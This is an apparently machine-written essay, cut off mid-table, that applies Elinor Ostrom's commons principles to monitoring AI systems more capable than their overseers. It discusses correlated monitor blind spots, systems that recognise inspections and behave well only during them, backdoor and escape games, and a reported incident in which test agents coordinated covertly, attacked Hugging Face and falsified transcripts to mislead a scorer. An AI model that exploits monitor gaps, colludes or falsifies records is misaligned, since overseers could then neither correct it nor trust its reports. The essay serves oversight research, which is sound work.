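# Polycentric Monitoring and Graduated Sanctions for AI Systems More Capable Than Their Overseers

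## Where the idea comes from and what it proposes for AI

Polycentric monitoring with graduated sanctions is a proposal for keeping a highly capable AI system within rules when its overseers are all less capable than it is. Several overseers watch the system, larger bodies check the overseers, and the penalties for breaking a rule start low and rise if the violation is serious or repeated. An overseer is any person, institution or other AI system that monitors the governed system and can trigger a response. The idea comes from the study of human institutions, especially those of farmers and villagers who share water, pasture or forest. Few studies cover the whole arrangement for an AI system more capable than its overseers.

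The proposal addresses the problem of an overseer who doesn't understand a task well enough to judge a more capable system's decisions. Faced with a plan it can't follow, the overseer may approve it on trust, reject it and lose the benefit of the system's ability, or spend so long checking it that the next hundred decisions go unreviewed. Similarly, a club chess player may be unable to tell whether a grandmaster's sacrifice is brilliant or a blunder, but can see at once if the grandmaster moves twice in a row. Much of the appeal of borrowing from institutions is that an observer may be able to see that a rule has been broken even without being able to judge the quality of the decisions. This approach is limited because a system can also do harm without breaking a rule.

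### Many centres of authority

The theory of polycentric government began with American cities. A metropolitan area contained counties, cities, special districts and state and federal agencies, and reformers wanted to merge the local units into one government. In *The Organization of Government in Metropolitan Areas*, Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren (1961) objected that the reformers treated having many governments as a disease. Their definition of a polycentric system, which the essay *Polycentrism* reproduces, begins with many centres of decision making that are formally independent of each other. These centres form a system to the extent that they take each other into account by competing, making contracts, cooperating, and turning to central mechanisms when they cannot settle a conflict.

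Formal independence is easy to establish. But the 1961 article warns, in a passage quoted by the political scientist Michael McGinnis, that whether the centres act independently in practice is an empirical question in each case. This applies directly to AI, since three overseers built on the same underlying model would be separate on an organisation chart but might still miss the same things.

Eleven years later Vincent Ostrom (1972), in *Polycentricity*, set out what such a system needs to work well. The units of government must match the scale of the problems they handle, they must be able to cooperate when it benefits them, and someone must be available to resolve their disputes. He also conceded that the 1961 article had neglected the general system of rules within which the centres act. Laws do not enforce themselves, he wrote, so every political order gives some people the power to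 sanction others. In a polycentric order, unlike a centralised one, no single office holds the ultimate monopoly on legitimate force.

### Eight principles from long-lived commons

Elinor Ostrom had worked with Vincent Ostrom and Tiebout while they developed the concept, as she recalls in *Beyond Markets and States*. Her own best-known research concerned common-pool resources: fisheries, forests, pastures and irrigation water, from which many people draw and where each unit taken leaves less for the rest. Many scholars expected the users to ruin such a resource unless a government or a private owner took charge. Elinor Ostrom (1990), in *Governing the Commons*, examined communities that had avoided ruin, some of them for centuries. Their particular rules differed so much that the rules could not explain the success, so she looked for features that the institutions shared. She found seven,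 plus an eighth in the larger systems:

1. It is clear who may draw on the resource and where the resource ends.
2. The rules on taking fit local conditions and the labour, materials or money that users owe.
3. Most people whom the rules affect can take part in changing them.
4. Monitors check the resource and the users' conduct, and they answer to the users or are users themselves.
5. Users who break a rule face penalties that depend on the seriousness and context of the offence.
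6. Users and officials can settle disputes quickly, cheaply and close to home.
7. Outside governments do not challenge the users' right to make their own rules.
8. Rule-making, monitoring, enforcement and the settling of disputes take place in several layers, with small units inside larger ones.

She called the list "quite speculative" and was not willing to claim that any item was necessary. She had also picked the cases because they had lasted, so although they are good for forming a hypothesis, they are a poor test of it.

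The proposal for AI is based on the fourth, fifth and eighth principles, and the irrigated plain around Valencia, the *huerta*, shows how they work together. In an ordinary dry season, the farmers along a channel take water in a fixed order, each for as long as his crops need it. Nobody knows exactly when his turn will come, so the next farmer in line waits near his gate, where he can easily watch both the farmer ahead of him and the ditch-rider, who patrols the canal regularly. Monitoring takes him almost no extra effort because he would be standing there anyway. The farmers elect a syndic, the canal's chief executive, who ranks above the ditch-riders. He must farm land on the canal himself and can lose his post if he handles the water unfairly.

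Disputes go to a water court, the Tribunal de las Aguas, which meets on Thursday mornings outside the cathedral. Its members are the syndics of seven canals, and a syndic steps aside when his own canal is involved. They question the parties and decide on the spot, using the rules of the canal in question. After the session, the same men may meet as a committee to coordinate all seven canals when water runs low. These institutions are nested, with each farmer belonging to a canal community, the communities sharing a court and a committee, and local, regional and national governments above them. Ostrom's reason for the layers is that problems differ by level. Farmers on one small channel can arrange their turns among themselves, but they cannot settle how the main river works should divide the flow.

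The best records of penalties come from a similar system at Castellón, where two books of fines survive. Officials imposed 441 fines in 1443 and 499 in 1486. Guards started about two-thirds of the actions and farmers the rest, and 42 per cent of the offences were attempts to get water out of turn or without a right to it. The syndic kept two-thirds of each fine and the accuser one-third. The rules authorised high fines, but officials charged a few pennies at most. The amount varied with the gravity of the offence, general economic conditions and probably the offender's means. Two-thirds of the people who paid a fine in a given year never appeared in the book again.

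Ostrom used these figures to estimate how well people obeyed the rules. About 1,000 households each had some 25 turns a year, which gave them roughly 25,000 chances to steal water. About 200 thefts were recorded, a rate of 0.8 per cent. Guards must have missed some thefts, but even four times the recorded number would be only 3.2 per cent.

Ostrom explains why such small fines work through what she calls, after the political scientist Margaret Levi, quasi-voluntary compliance. Most farmers are willing to follow the rules provided that others do too. Catching a thief stops the theft and damages his reputation somewhat. It also shows him that anyone else who steals will probably be caught, which reassures him that others are generally following the rules. A heavy fine on a normally honest farmer in a desperate week would add little to this and might turn him against the system. Penalties rise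 for repeat offenders. The Japanese mountain villages in the same book had more levels of penalty. Patrolmen took cash and sake from casual offenders. The village confiscated harvest, tools and horses, and charged a fine for the return of the tools and horses. In the worst cases it ostracised or banished people. A patrolman in the village of Hirano once met a group of thirty intruders, including heads of leading households, who thought that the headman had set the opening day too late for their crops. Their penalty was a donation to the village school.

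A higher layer can fail even when the one below it works well. Sanchis Ibor's *Las instituciones horizontales de gestión colectiva del riego* examines the failure, between 1850 and 1883, of a general irrigation syndicate meant to work at a higher level than the Valencia court, which served seven canals on the same river.

### How the principles held up

Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás tested the list more broadly in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (2010). They drew 77 separate cases from 91 studies published since Ostrom's book. For each case they recorded whether the community met each principle and whether it managed its resource successfully over the long term, leaving a blank where the original study was unclear. A case counted in a principle's favour if the community met the principle and succeeded, or did not meet it and failed. Every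 principle had at least twice as many cases for it as against it, but the margins for the parts that matter here vary a good deal. The success counts below are derived from their published cross-tabulations.

| Feature | Cases | Successes where present | Successes where absent | Cases for, per case against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitors exist | 63 | 32 of 42 | 3 of 21 | 3.8 |
| Monitors answer to the users | 38 | 27 of 28 | 2 of 10 | 11.7 |
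| Graduated sanctions | 36 | 13 of 20 | 4 of 16 | 2.3 |
| Nested layers | 51 | 27 of 40 | 4 of 11 | 2.0 |

Accountable monitors have by far the strongest support of the group, with the best ratio of anything in the review. Two forests in Nepal show how accountable and unaccountable monitoring can differ. In one, the users hired, paid and supervised two monitors. In the other, local authorities paid the guards, the users had no part in supervising them, and people had begun to take too much timber by the end of the study. Graduated sanctions have weaker support, perhaps partly because a schedule of penalties is easy to adopt but hard to apply. Cox and colleagues describe three communities in Maharashtra, India, that had all adopted graduated sanctions. Only one enforced them strictly, and it was the only one that managed its forest well. Nesting has the weakest support of the group, and its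 association with success was statistically significant only at the 10 per cent level.

These are correlations, which can mislead. In one sample of 95 community-managed forests in India, the forests with guards were in worse condition. The researchers concluded that villagers had hired guards because the forests were already in trouble. Some critics hold that the principles describe only the surface of communities whose members already trust and depend on each other, and that this mutual dependence explains their success. Cox and colleagues also left open whether the principles apply at larger scales, since they had not analysed large systems outside the community setting. Their data include no case where the governed party was much cleverer than its monitors.

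### Carrying the scheme over to AI

Writers who apply Ostrom's principles to AI differ on whom the rules govern. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, restates the eight principles for communities that share data, computing power and trained models. The penalties in his scheme fall on members who misuse these shared resources, so a model is comparable to the water in an irrigation system. Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, treats AI agents as comparable to the irrigators. He describes a firm as a set of people and algorithms that may each pursue their own narrow ends, and he models Ostrom's principles as mechanisms that change the payoffs so that cooperation becomes worthwhile.

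In the problem of the weaker overseer, the governed party has to be the AI system. But public discussion of AI regulation usually concerns the company that builds or runs the system. It is easy to confuse the system with the company because people use the same terms, such as audits, violations and penalties, for both. The table shows one way to fill in the parts for each.

| Part | Valencia | The AI system as target | The company as target |
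|---|---|---|---|
| Governed party | Irrigator | A model or agent in operation | Developer or operator |
| Typical violation | Taking water out of turn | Using access it has no permission to use | Skipping a required test, hiding an incident |
| Who watches | Next farmer, ditch-rider, syndic | Other AI systems, human reviewers, the operator | Auditors, regulators, employees |
| Rising penalties | Small fines that vary with the offence | Warning, narrower permissions, suspension, shutdown | Warning, fine, restricted licence, ban |
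| Body above the watchers | Water court | The operator's oversight board, then a regulator | Courts and legislatures |

A company responds to fines for much the same reasons as an irrigator does: it has money, a reputation and a future to protect. An AI system may have none of these at stake. Some designers propose a "governance graph" for such systems, a public, machine-readable set of ranks from active to suspended, but it deters a system only if the system's behaviour depends on its rank. A fine on the company affects the system only through the changes the company then makes, and the company cannot correct conduct it failed to recognise. Penalties on the system also cost the company revenue, which gives a company that monitors its own product a reason to overlook its violations. This is why a body above the company matters. In a nested arrangement, the company oversees the system and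 the regulator oversees the company. A regulator that sees only the company's reports cannot observe the system itself.

In Valencia, the same people obey the rules, monitor compliance and suffer from the thefts, whereas with AI these roles are separate. Monitors who answered to the governed AI system would be worthless, so the accountability that had strong support in the Cox review must be to the people whom a violation would harm. Taken literally, the third principle would give the AI system a vote on its own rules. A Valencian farmer watches the gate because he wants the water next. An AI overseer has no such stake, so its designers must supply a motive or train it to watch carefully. Ostrom also noted that her irrigators and villagers did not differ greatly in skills and knowledge. That similarity is absent by definition when an AI system is more capable than its overseers.

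### Visible, recognised, punished

Whichever party is the target, a violation meets its penalty only if three things happen. Some overseer must be in a position to observe the act. The share of the governed system's relevant actions for which this holds is the *coverage*. The overseer must then recognise the act as a violation, which it does with a probability known as the *detection rate*. Finally the prescribed consequence must follow, and the probability that it does so is the *enforcement rate*. Multiplied together, they give the chance that a violation is punished:

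chance of punishment = coverage × detection rate × enforcement rate

If the three values are 90, 80 and 50 per cent, for example, the result is 36 per cent. The formula assumes that violations fall inside the overseers' view as often as other actions do. A system that knows where its overseers look can cheat elsewhere, and if it does, the true figure is lower than the calculated one.

The Castellón books contain only offences that passed all three hurdles. If just 36 per cent of thefts did so, the recorded theft rate of 0.8 per cent would imply a true rate of about 2.2 per cent, which the community could evidently tolerate. The same arithmetic is less reassuring for AI, because a short list of recorded violations can mean either that the system is obedient or that the overseer recognises very few violations.

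The more harm a single violation can do, the higher the chance of punishment must be. Valencia's system tolerated some theft, and Ostrom thought that tolerance was part of its strength. But she also reported that during a severe drought in the Japanese village of Shiwa, one broken dike could do so much harm, and even the guards were so tempted to break one, that the village needed complete compliance. Every adult man in the village patrolled the dikes each night, all watching one another, until the emergency ended.

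## Layered monitoring: what is seen and what is recognised

The chance that a violation is punished is p = c × d × e, where c is coverage, d is the detection rate and e is the enforcement rate. This simplified formula treats all violations alike and assumes that the three factors do not affect one another, although an overseer with more to look at will probably recognise less of it. It still shows where an extra monitor helps and where it doesn't.

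Layered monitoring means that several monitors check the same actions, and it works mostly by raising d. If three monitors each miss 20 per cent of violations, their misses are independent, and one alarm is enough to trigger a response, only 0.8 per cent of violations get past all three (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2).

Now suppose that all three monitors share a quarter of their misses, perhaps because nobody trained any of them on a certain kind of violation. These shared misses are 5 per cent of all violations. Each monitor's remaining misses, 15 per cent of violations, still coincide by chance about 0.3 per cent of the time, so all three monitors miss about 5.3 per cent of violations. The 5 per cent is a common-cause failure, meaning one that disables several supposedly independent safeguards at once. Adding monitors with the same flaw can reduce the 0.3 per cent missed by chance, but it cannot reduce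 the 5 per cent.

| Arrangement | c | d | e | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 0.7 | 0.80 | 0.9 | 0.50 |
| Three monitors, independent misses | 0.7 | 0.992 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Three monitors, a quarter of misses in common | 0.7 | 0.947 | 0.9 | 0.60 |
| The same three with wider coverage | 0.9 | 0.947 | 0.9 | 0.77 |

Going from one monitor to three raises p by ten points, even with the common flaw. After that, coverage limits what extra layers can achieve. Even three infallible monitors would leave p at 0.63, because 30 per cent of violations happen outside their view. Widening coverage from 70 to 90 per cent of actions adds seventeen points.

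Misses shared by all three monitors do almost no harm, as the table suggests, if a violator picks violations at random. But a system that learned which violations all three overlook could commit only those, and its detection rate would then be close to zero.

The rule that one alarm suffices also increases false alarms. If each monitor wrongly flags 2 per cent of lawful actions, three independent monitors together raise 588 false alarms in every 10,000 lawful actions. Requiring two of the three to agree cuts that to about 12, but raises the share of violations missed from 0.8 to 10.4 per cent. An operator has to choose between these errors, and one that receives too many false alarms will probably stop responding to true ones, which lowers e.

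### Blind spots in common

The size of the common part for real monitors is an empirical question, and engineers faced it long before language models. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) cites 2001 work by Bev Littlewood and colleagues, which showed that the reliability of a redundant system depends on how often its parts fail together. It also cites a later paper that applied the argument to security, where the common cause is an adversary.

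*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest measurement for language models. It compared over 350 models and measured how often two models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong answer. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, they did so 60 per cent of the time, compared with one-third if they had guessed randomly among the wrong options. On another, with 349 models, the figures were 42 per cent and about 13 per cent. Agreement was higher between models from the same company or with the same architecture, and also between accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Some agreement is expected because some wrong options are more tempting than others. The cause hardly matters to an operator choosing monitors, because a mistake that every monitor makes is still missed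 by all of them.

Better models tend to make the same mistakes, which is a problem for this proposal because it would naturally use the best available models as overseers. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) examined this tendency with a stricter measure in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Two models that are each right 90 per cent of the time will often agree just because both are usually right. The measure therefore takes the observed agreement, subtracts the agreement expected from two independent models of the same accuracy, and divides by the largest value that difference could have. Zero means no more similarity than chance, and one means complete similarity. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy, compared each model with others in its group from different developers, and found that similarity rose with capability.

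Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge the free-text answers of 39 others without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, and this remained true after the researchers controlled for each model's accuracy. A monitor that resembles the governed system may therefore be lenient when both are wrong. However, the data were multiple-choice tests, and the researchers did not show that similarity causes the leniency. Showing that would require making a model less similar without making it worse, and nobody has a good way to do this.

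Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, turned the same problem into a head count. Nine models from seven families each decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, for 1,000 pairs that 100 people had already labelled. Kohli then calculated how many independent judges would carry as much information as these nine:

effective judges = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

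Here k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. Nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. As k grows, the formula approaches 1 ÷ r, so a panel of any size with this correlation is equivalent to at most about 2.6 independent judges. The first five judges provided 90 per cent of the independence of all nine.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. A typical judge erred on about a third of the pairs, so roughly a sixth of its errors were shared by all nine. That is somewhat below the quarter assumed in the worked example. However, Kohli treated the majority label of the 100 people as correct, so some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. The task was also quite different from catching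 an AI system in a violation.

Much of this research measures majority votes, which are a poor guide to how well a panel would raise alarms. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of fifteen models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, less often than the best single model, which was right on 90.5 per cent. Yet at least one of the fifteen was right on 98.4 per cent. If one correct alarm is enough, a panel like that would seldom miss a problem. But someone would still have to tell correct alarms from false ones, and the study found no way of identifying the right answer without already knowing it.

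The evidence for the obvious remedy, buying monitors from different makers, is disappointing. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that judges from different model families did not consistently make more diverse errors. Retraining one base model from a different random starting point added the equivalent of only 0.11 of a judge. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), an auditor from another family shared as many errors with the judge as one from the same family. Pairing a model that was reluctant to commit itself with a decisive one did help. Replacing the judge with the two-stage arrangement whose errors overlapped least with the judge's own improved results by 10.0 points, compared with 3.0 for the arrangement with the greatest overlap. The study compared only six arrangements and presents this as an observation, not a law.

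Useful monitors also seem to be less diverse than weak ones. *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity* (2026) found diversity mainly among monitors that detect little, and found that it shrank as monitors became good enough to use. An operator would do best to measure overlap directly, by planting known violations and counting how many get past every monitor. Watching for disagreement among the monitors is no substitute because, as *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out, an error that all judges make shifts their average without producing any disagreement.

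Human reviewers may make different mistakes from the other layers of monitoring, but they lose that advantage when they defer to the machine. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, told people that a model was right most of the time but not always, and had them check its long answers with their own online research. The participants became more confident in the answers afterwards, including the wrong ones. In a separate study with 192 participants, reading arguments for both possible answers made people more accurate when the model was wrong, but not overall. The model was a version of GPT-4, which is now old. Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier, more hopeful experiment and concluded that its human reviewers had probably done well because they knew things that the model didn't. Reviewers have less of this independent knowledge to contribute as models learn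 more.

### Evidence in front of the monitor

A violation within coverage can go unrecognised because of common errors or because the monitor never makes the right comparison. *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) distinguishes the second failure from cases in which the evidence is missing.

The experiments concern an online service with many customers. A customer asks an assistant for a personal detail, such as a delivery address, and the assistant states one. A monitor reads the exchange and either approves or blocks it. In half of the cases the detail belongs to somebody else. The experiments used 40 such settings and scored monitors by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of leaks blocked and the share of clean exchanges approved. A monitor that guesses or always gives the same verdict scores 50 per cent.

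Xu could set how visible the leaks were. At one extreme, the other customer's address is as plausible as the right one, so the exchange looks the same whether or not a leak has occurred. No monitor can beat 50 per cent there, however clever it is. At the other extreme, the assistant gives a blood group when the customer asked for an address. Between the two, the best possible score follows from a standard result in statistics:

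best balanced accuracy = ½ + ½ × TV

TV is the total variation distance, which is 0 when clean and leaking exchanges are indistinguishable and 1 when every exchange can be identified as one or the other. The oversight gap is the difference between this ceiling and the monitor's score, so it measures only the available evidence that the monitor failed to use.

Nine language models served as monitors. When the leaks were invisible, all nine scored about 50 per cent, as expected. When every leak was a glaring mismatch, a 20-line checking program scored 100 per cent, while the models averaged 60.9 per cent and the best reached 70.

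Xu argues that a lack of capability does not explain most of this shortfall. The models with the largest gaps were not noticeably weaker than the others, and the task is trivial, as the short program shows. One extra instruction, to check whether the value was of the right kind for the field, raised the seven tested models' average from 58.9 to 83.8 per cent and closed 61 per cent of their gap. The same instruction made no difference when the leaks were invisible, so it had not merely given the answer away.

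The argument is good, but it proves less than the paper's subtitle, *What LLM Safety Monitors Miss, and Why It Is Not Capability*, suggests. With nine models, the study could detect only a strong link with capability, and the most advanced models were GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, both well behind the current leaders. Working out what to check without being prompted is also a capability in the ordinary sense. Xu leaves the last 16.2 points unexplained and accepts that capability may account for some of them.

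A second set of experiments bears on the difference between seeing and recognising. Xu gave the monitors more evidence, a rule for using it, or both, and tested them on leaks that a single exchange cannot reveal.

| What the monitor had | Without a rule | With a rule |
|---|---|---|
| One exchange | 50.5% | 50.4% |
| A second run with the other customer's data changed | 65.8% | 90.0% |
| The customer's true stored value | 68.2% | 100.0% |

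In the top right-hand cell, the models had to predict the second run and compare it with the first. Their predictions were almost always wrong, so the rule did not help them. Real evidence without a rule helped only a little. The farmer at the gate in Valencia had both evidence and a rule, since he could see who was taking water and knew whose turn it was.

A company may record every word its system produces and still have no coverage of violations that show only as a difference between two runs, such as deliberate underperformance or behaving better under observation. Running the system twice costs money, and someone has to decide which differences count. When Xu's monitors compared only the requested detail, they caught 99.7 per cent of leaks there but 1.4 per cent of those elsewhere in the reply. Comparing everything raised the detection rate for leaks elsewhere to 90.4 per cent, but the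 monitors also flagged 75.7 per cent of clean exchanges.

An earlier version of the benchmark had a flaw that two leading models both missed when they checked all 40 settings. A simple statistical test then showed that the leaked value was the larger or later one in 25 of 28 comparable pairs, so monitors could score well without detecting anything. Xu had to withdraw three findings as a result.

Newer models still have this problem. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested eight current models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, as monitors of long software projects. In one part, the researchers had altered five documented behaviours in each program in ways that its existing tests did not catch. In another, the monitors read records of real sessions and had to find a decision that the user later objected to. All eight models missed many of these.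 They did better in most settings when software had first sorted the evidence into linked groups of conditions, actions and results, although this, like Xu's extra instruction, gave them no new facts.

### Random inspection

Checking everything, let alone running it twice, is often too expensive. Overseers usually inspect a random sample instead, which lets them partly choose c. The standard model is the inspection game, in which one party decides whether to break the rules and the other, without knowing that decision, decides whether to inspect.

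Suppose the governed party gains 2 units from a violation and loses 8 from the penalty. An inspection detects a violation 80 per cent of the time, and detection always leads to the penalty. If the inspector checks a share q of actions, the expected penalty for a violation is q × 0.8 × 8, or 6.4q, which exceeds the gain of 2 once q passes about 31 per cent. The inspector loses 1 unit by inspecting and gains 10 by catching a violation. If a share v of actions are violations, inspecting is worthwhile only when v × 0.8 × 10 is more than 1, so v must be above 12.5 per cent.

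Neither side can settle on a fixed choice. If the inspector always checks, the governed party complies and the checks waste money. If the inspector then stops checking, the governed party gains by violating again. The game is in equilibrium only when the inspector checks 31 per cent of the time and the governed party violates 12.5 per cent of the time. The violation rate depends entirely on the inspector's costs and rewards. Doubling the inspector's reward for catching a violation halves the rate, while a larger penalty, in this model, lets the inspector check less often but doesn't reduce violations.

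Monitors need a reason to monitor. In *Irrigation Institutions and the Games Irrigators Play* (1991), Franz Weissing and Elinor Ostrom considered this problem for farmers who have no guards and must enforce the rules themselves. If watching takes effort and brings a farmer nothing, he will leave it to his neighbours, who will reason the same way. The rules at Castellón rewarded watching by giving the accuser a third of each fine, and the queue at Valencia made it easier by putting the next farmer beside the gate.

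The owner of an automated monitor can set it to check 35 per cent of actions indefinitely, even if it never finds a violation. In the example, that fixed rate would make violation a losing choice every time. But the owner pays for the computing and can lower the rate, and after a year of clean results the checks will look like a waste of money. Whoever controls the settings, rather than the monitor itself, therefore needs a motive to keep checking. Training a monitor raises a similar problem, because rewarding it only for catches gives it an incentive to raise false alarms.

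The model also assumes that the governed party can't tell when it is being inspected. This was roughly true of irrigators but may not be true of an AI system, because tests often differ from ordinary work in ways that a capable system could detect. Suppose that the operator inspects 30 per cent of sessions, and that the system recognises four-fifths of those inspections, behaves well in them and breaks the rules in every other session. The operator then inspects only 6 per cent of all sessions while a violation is taking place, and misses violations in another 70 per cent. The chance that any given violation is inspected falls from 30 per cent to about 8 per cent. The operator would also underestimate how often the system breaks the rules, because it would find violations in one in five inspected sessions when the fraction across all sessions is about three in four.

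Xu acknowledges the same weakness in running a system twice. A system that knows it is being probed can behave well on the probe, so the method certifies particular runs but provides little evidence of the system's general disposition. One partial remedy is to let the system do its ordinary work and choose afterwards which records to examine, so that there is no inspection to recognise when it acts. This review comes too late to prevent harm and depends on records the system has been unable to alter.

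### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents running inside OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It ran the agents in an environment it believed was isolated, and left out several safeguards it applies to its products so that the test would show the models' full ability.

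METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent two staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research to investigate on OpenAI's premises. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that were supposed to have no contact with one another used an unsanctioned message board. Within six days they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on it, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. Many had been given tasks that were impossible by mistake, and were looking for ways to get a passing score anyway.

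According to the technical report that OpenAI published in August 2026, agents reached the public internet on 8 July and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, eleven days after it began and six days after the break-in had ended, and linked it to Hugging Face the next day. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face had already announced the previous week that an autonomous system of AI agents was responsible, but did not know which model was behind it. Hugging Face could see the damage but not its source, and OpenAI did not notice the damage for days even though the source was on its own computers.

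This was mainly a failure of coverage. OpenAI states that the guardrails it uses on its products would have identified the activity as unsafe. If that is right, the monitors were good enough to detect the activity but did not cover these agents, so p was zero. This is OpenAI's own claim, and METR did not set out to check the company's report. Monitoring each agent separately would also have missed part of what mattered, because the agents achieved things together that none could have managed alone.

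Gaps in coverage do not explain everything. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises that OpenAI had received warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. The staff who investigated traced it to a test of the same kind, found the improvised message board and advised that there was no need to stop the run. Monitoring had covered that violation and staff had at least partly recognised it, but the response failed. After a second alert on 5 July, OpenAI took the affected service offline and removed the agents' access, then resumed testing two days later. OpenAI concedes in its report that the leaders responsible for incident response had not grasped the significance of the communication between agents.

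The agents' behaviour also departs from the inspection game, in which the only choices are to comply or to violate. Their recorded reasoning shows that many expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and disqualify improper solutions, although, as METR understands it, OpenAI never had such a check in place. Expecting a check did not make these agents comply. Many of them worked on ways to mislead the scorer or change the record, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts METR evaluated were falsified in places, always on a small scale. An overseer that relies on examining records afterwards would have to keep them where the agents cannot alter them.

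The investigation also had coverage problems. METR had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and used AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable, for much of the reading. A small part of the agents' communication was missing from the data.

All of this began inside one company, which could in principle observe everything its agents did. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) distinguish this case from two harder ones. In the first, several organisations place their agents in a common environment under agreed rules, and none of them can observe or control the whole. In the second, agents meet on the open internet and no authority governs them all. Failures between agents can then be beyond the reach of any single organisation's controls, and what the agents do together might go unmonitored even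 if each company has complete coverage of its own agents.

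## Chains of overseers from weak to strong

In a chain of overseers, people check a weak model, the weak model checks a stronger one, and the stronger one, once people have come to trust it, checks a model that is stronger still. Every link has to hold, whereas only one of several monitors watching a system side by side needs to succeed. If one link fails, every later check depends on a model that people should not have trusted. If each link independently holds 80 per cent of the time, a three-link chain holds 51 per cent of the time and a ten-link chain holds 11 per cent of the time. For a ten-link chain to hold 90 per cent of the time, each link would have to hold almost 99 per cent of the time.

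People accept these odds because each link faces a smaller capability gap. Someone who cannot check a very capable system may still be able to check one slightly more capable than they are, which can then check the next. A chain works better than a single direct step only if the smaller gaps help more than the extra links hurt. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this trade-off in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. They call the chain nested scalable oversight, after "scalable oversight", the usual name for methods that let weaker overseers supervise stronger AI systems.

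### Guards and Houdinis

Engels and colleagues treat oversight as a game. A player called the Houdini tries to get away with something, and a player called the Guard, usually the less capable of the two, tries to stop it. Up to fourteen language models played both roles against one another. From the results, the researchers gave each model two ratings per game, one as Guard and one as Houdini, on the Elo scale familiar from chess. If the Guard's rating is G and the Houdini's is H, then:

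chance that the Guard wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((H − G) ÷ 400))

The Guard wins 50 per cent of the time when its rating equals the Houdini's, 24 per cent when it is rated 200 points lower, and 9 per cent when it is rated 400 points lower.

The researchers measured each model's general ability by its score on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard on which people vote for the better of two models' answers. They assumed that skill at a particular game depends on general ability in three stages. At first the model is too weak to play at all, and a little more general ability makes no difference. Then its rating in the game rises in a straight line as general ability increases. Finally the rating levels off because there is nothing left to learn, as with two perfect players of noughts and crosses, who always draw. In the middle stage, a slope of 1 means that 100 extra points of general ability bring 100 extra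 points in the game, while a slope near zero means that extra general ability hardly helps.

Engels and colleagues first ran a test with a simple counting game, in which players take turns counting up by between one and four, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The models wrote programs to play it, and their ratings followed the three stages, although some of the weaker models did not fit the pattern. The researchers then used four games closer to real oversight.

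In *Mafia*, one model secretly plays a killer among five villagers, who discuss their suspicions each day and vote to eliminate someone. More capable models did better in both roles, but ability helped the villagers more than the killer.

In *Debate*, two models argue for opposite answers over three rounds, and a judge (the Guard) picks the winner without seeing the source text. More capable judges were right more often. More capable debaters did not win more often, which the researchers had expected because the debaters argue against each other. Both results held on three of the four question sets, while on the fourth, capability made little difference for judges or debaters. Each set had only 20 questions.

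In *Backdoor Code*, the Houdini alters a working program so that it passes its usual tests but gives a wrong answer to one chosen input. The Guard reads the program five times and decides by majority vote whether it contains a backdoor. Greater capability helped the Houdini far more than the Guard, but this reflects skill at programming rather than at hiding things. More capable Houdinis produced more working backdoors, yet the Guard was no more likely to miss one written by a stronger model.

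In *Wargames*, an AI (the Houdini) at an imaginary company tries to escape over five simulated months while a monitor (the Guard) tries to stop it. A third model narrates and decides at the end whether the AI got out. Models with greater general ability were better Guards but hardly better Houdinis, even after a rule change meant to give clever Houdinis more scope. The models may have been too alike for ability to matter, since they all used roughly the same strategies. The narrator also reused details, and the same scientist, Dr Anya Sharma, appeared in 12 per cent of the transcripts as the person the AI was trying to manipulate.

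### When another link helps

The chain model divides the gap in general capability between the first Guard and the final Houdini into equal steps. Each Guard oversees a Houdini one step above it, and if the Guard wins, that Houdini becomes the next Guard. The chance that the whole chain holds is the product of the Guards' chances of winning.

The result also depends on the task gap, which is the final Houdini's rating in the game minus the first Guard's. With a general gap of D, a task gap of T, n links and both slopes equal to 1, the formula is:

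chance that the chain holds = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((T − D + D ÷ n) ÷ 400))^n

For a general gap of 400 points, it gives these results:

| Links | Each link, task gap 0 | Whole chain, task gap 0 | Each link, task gap 400 | Whole chain, task gap 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 2 | 76.0% | 57.7% | 24.0% | 5.8% |
| 3 | 82.3% | 55.7% | 31.7% | 3.2% |

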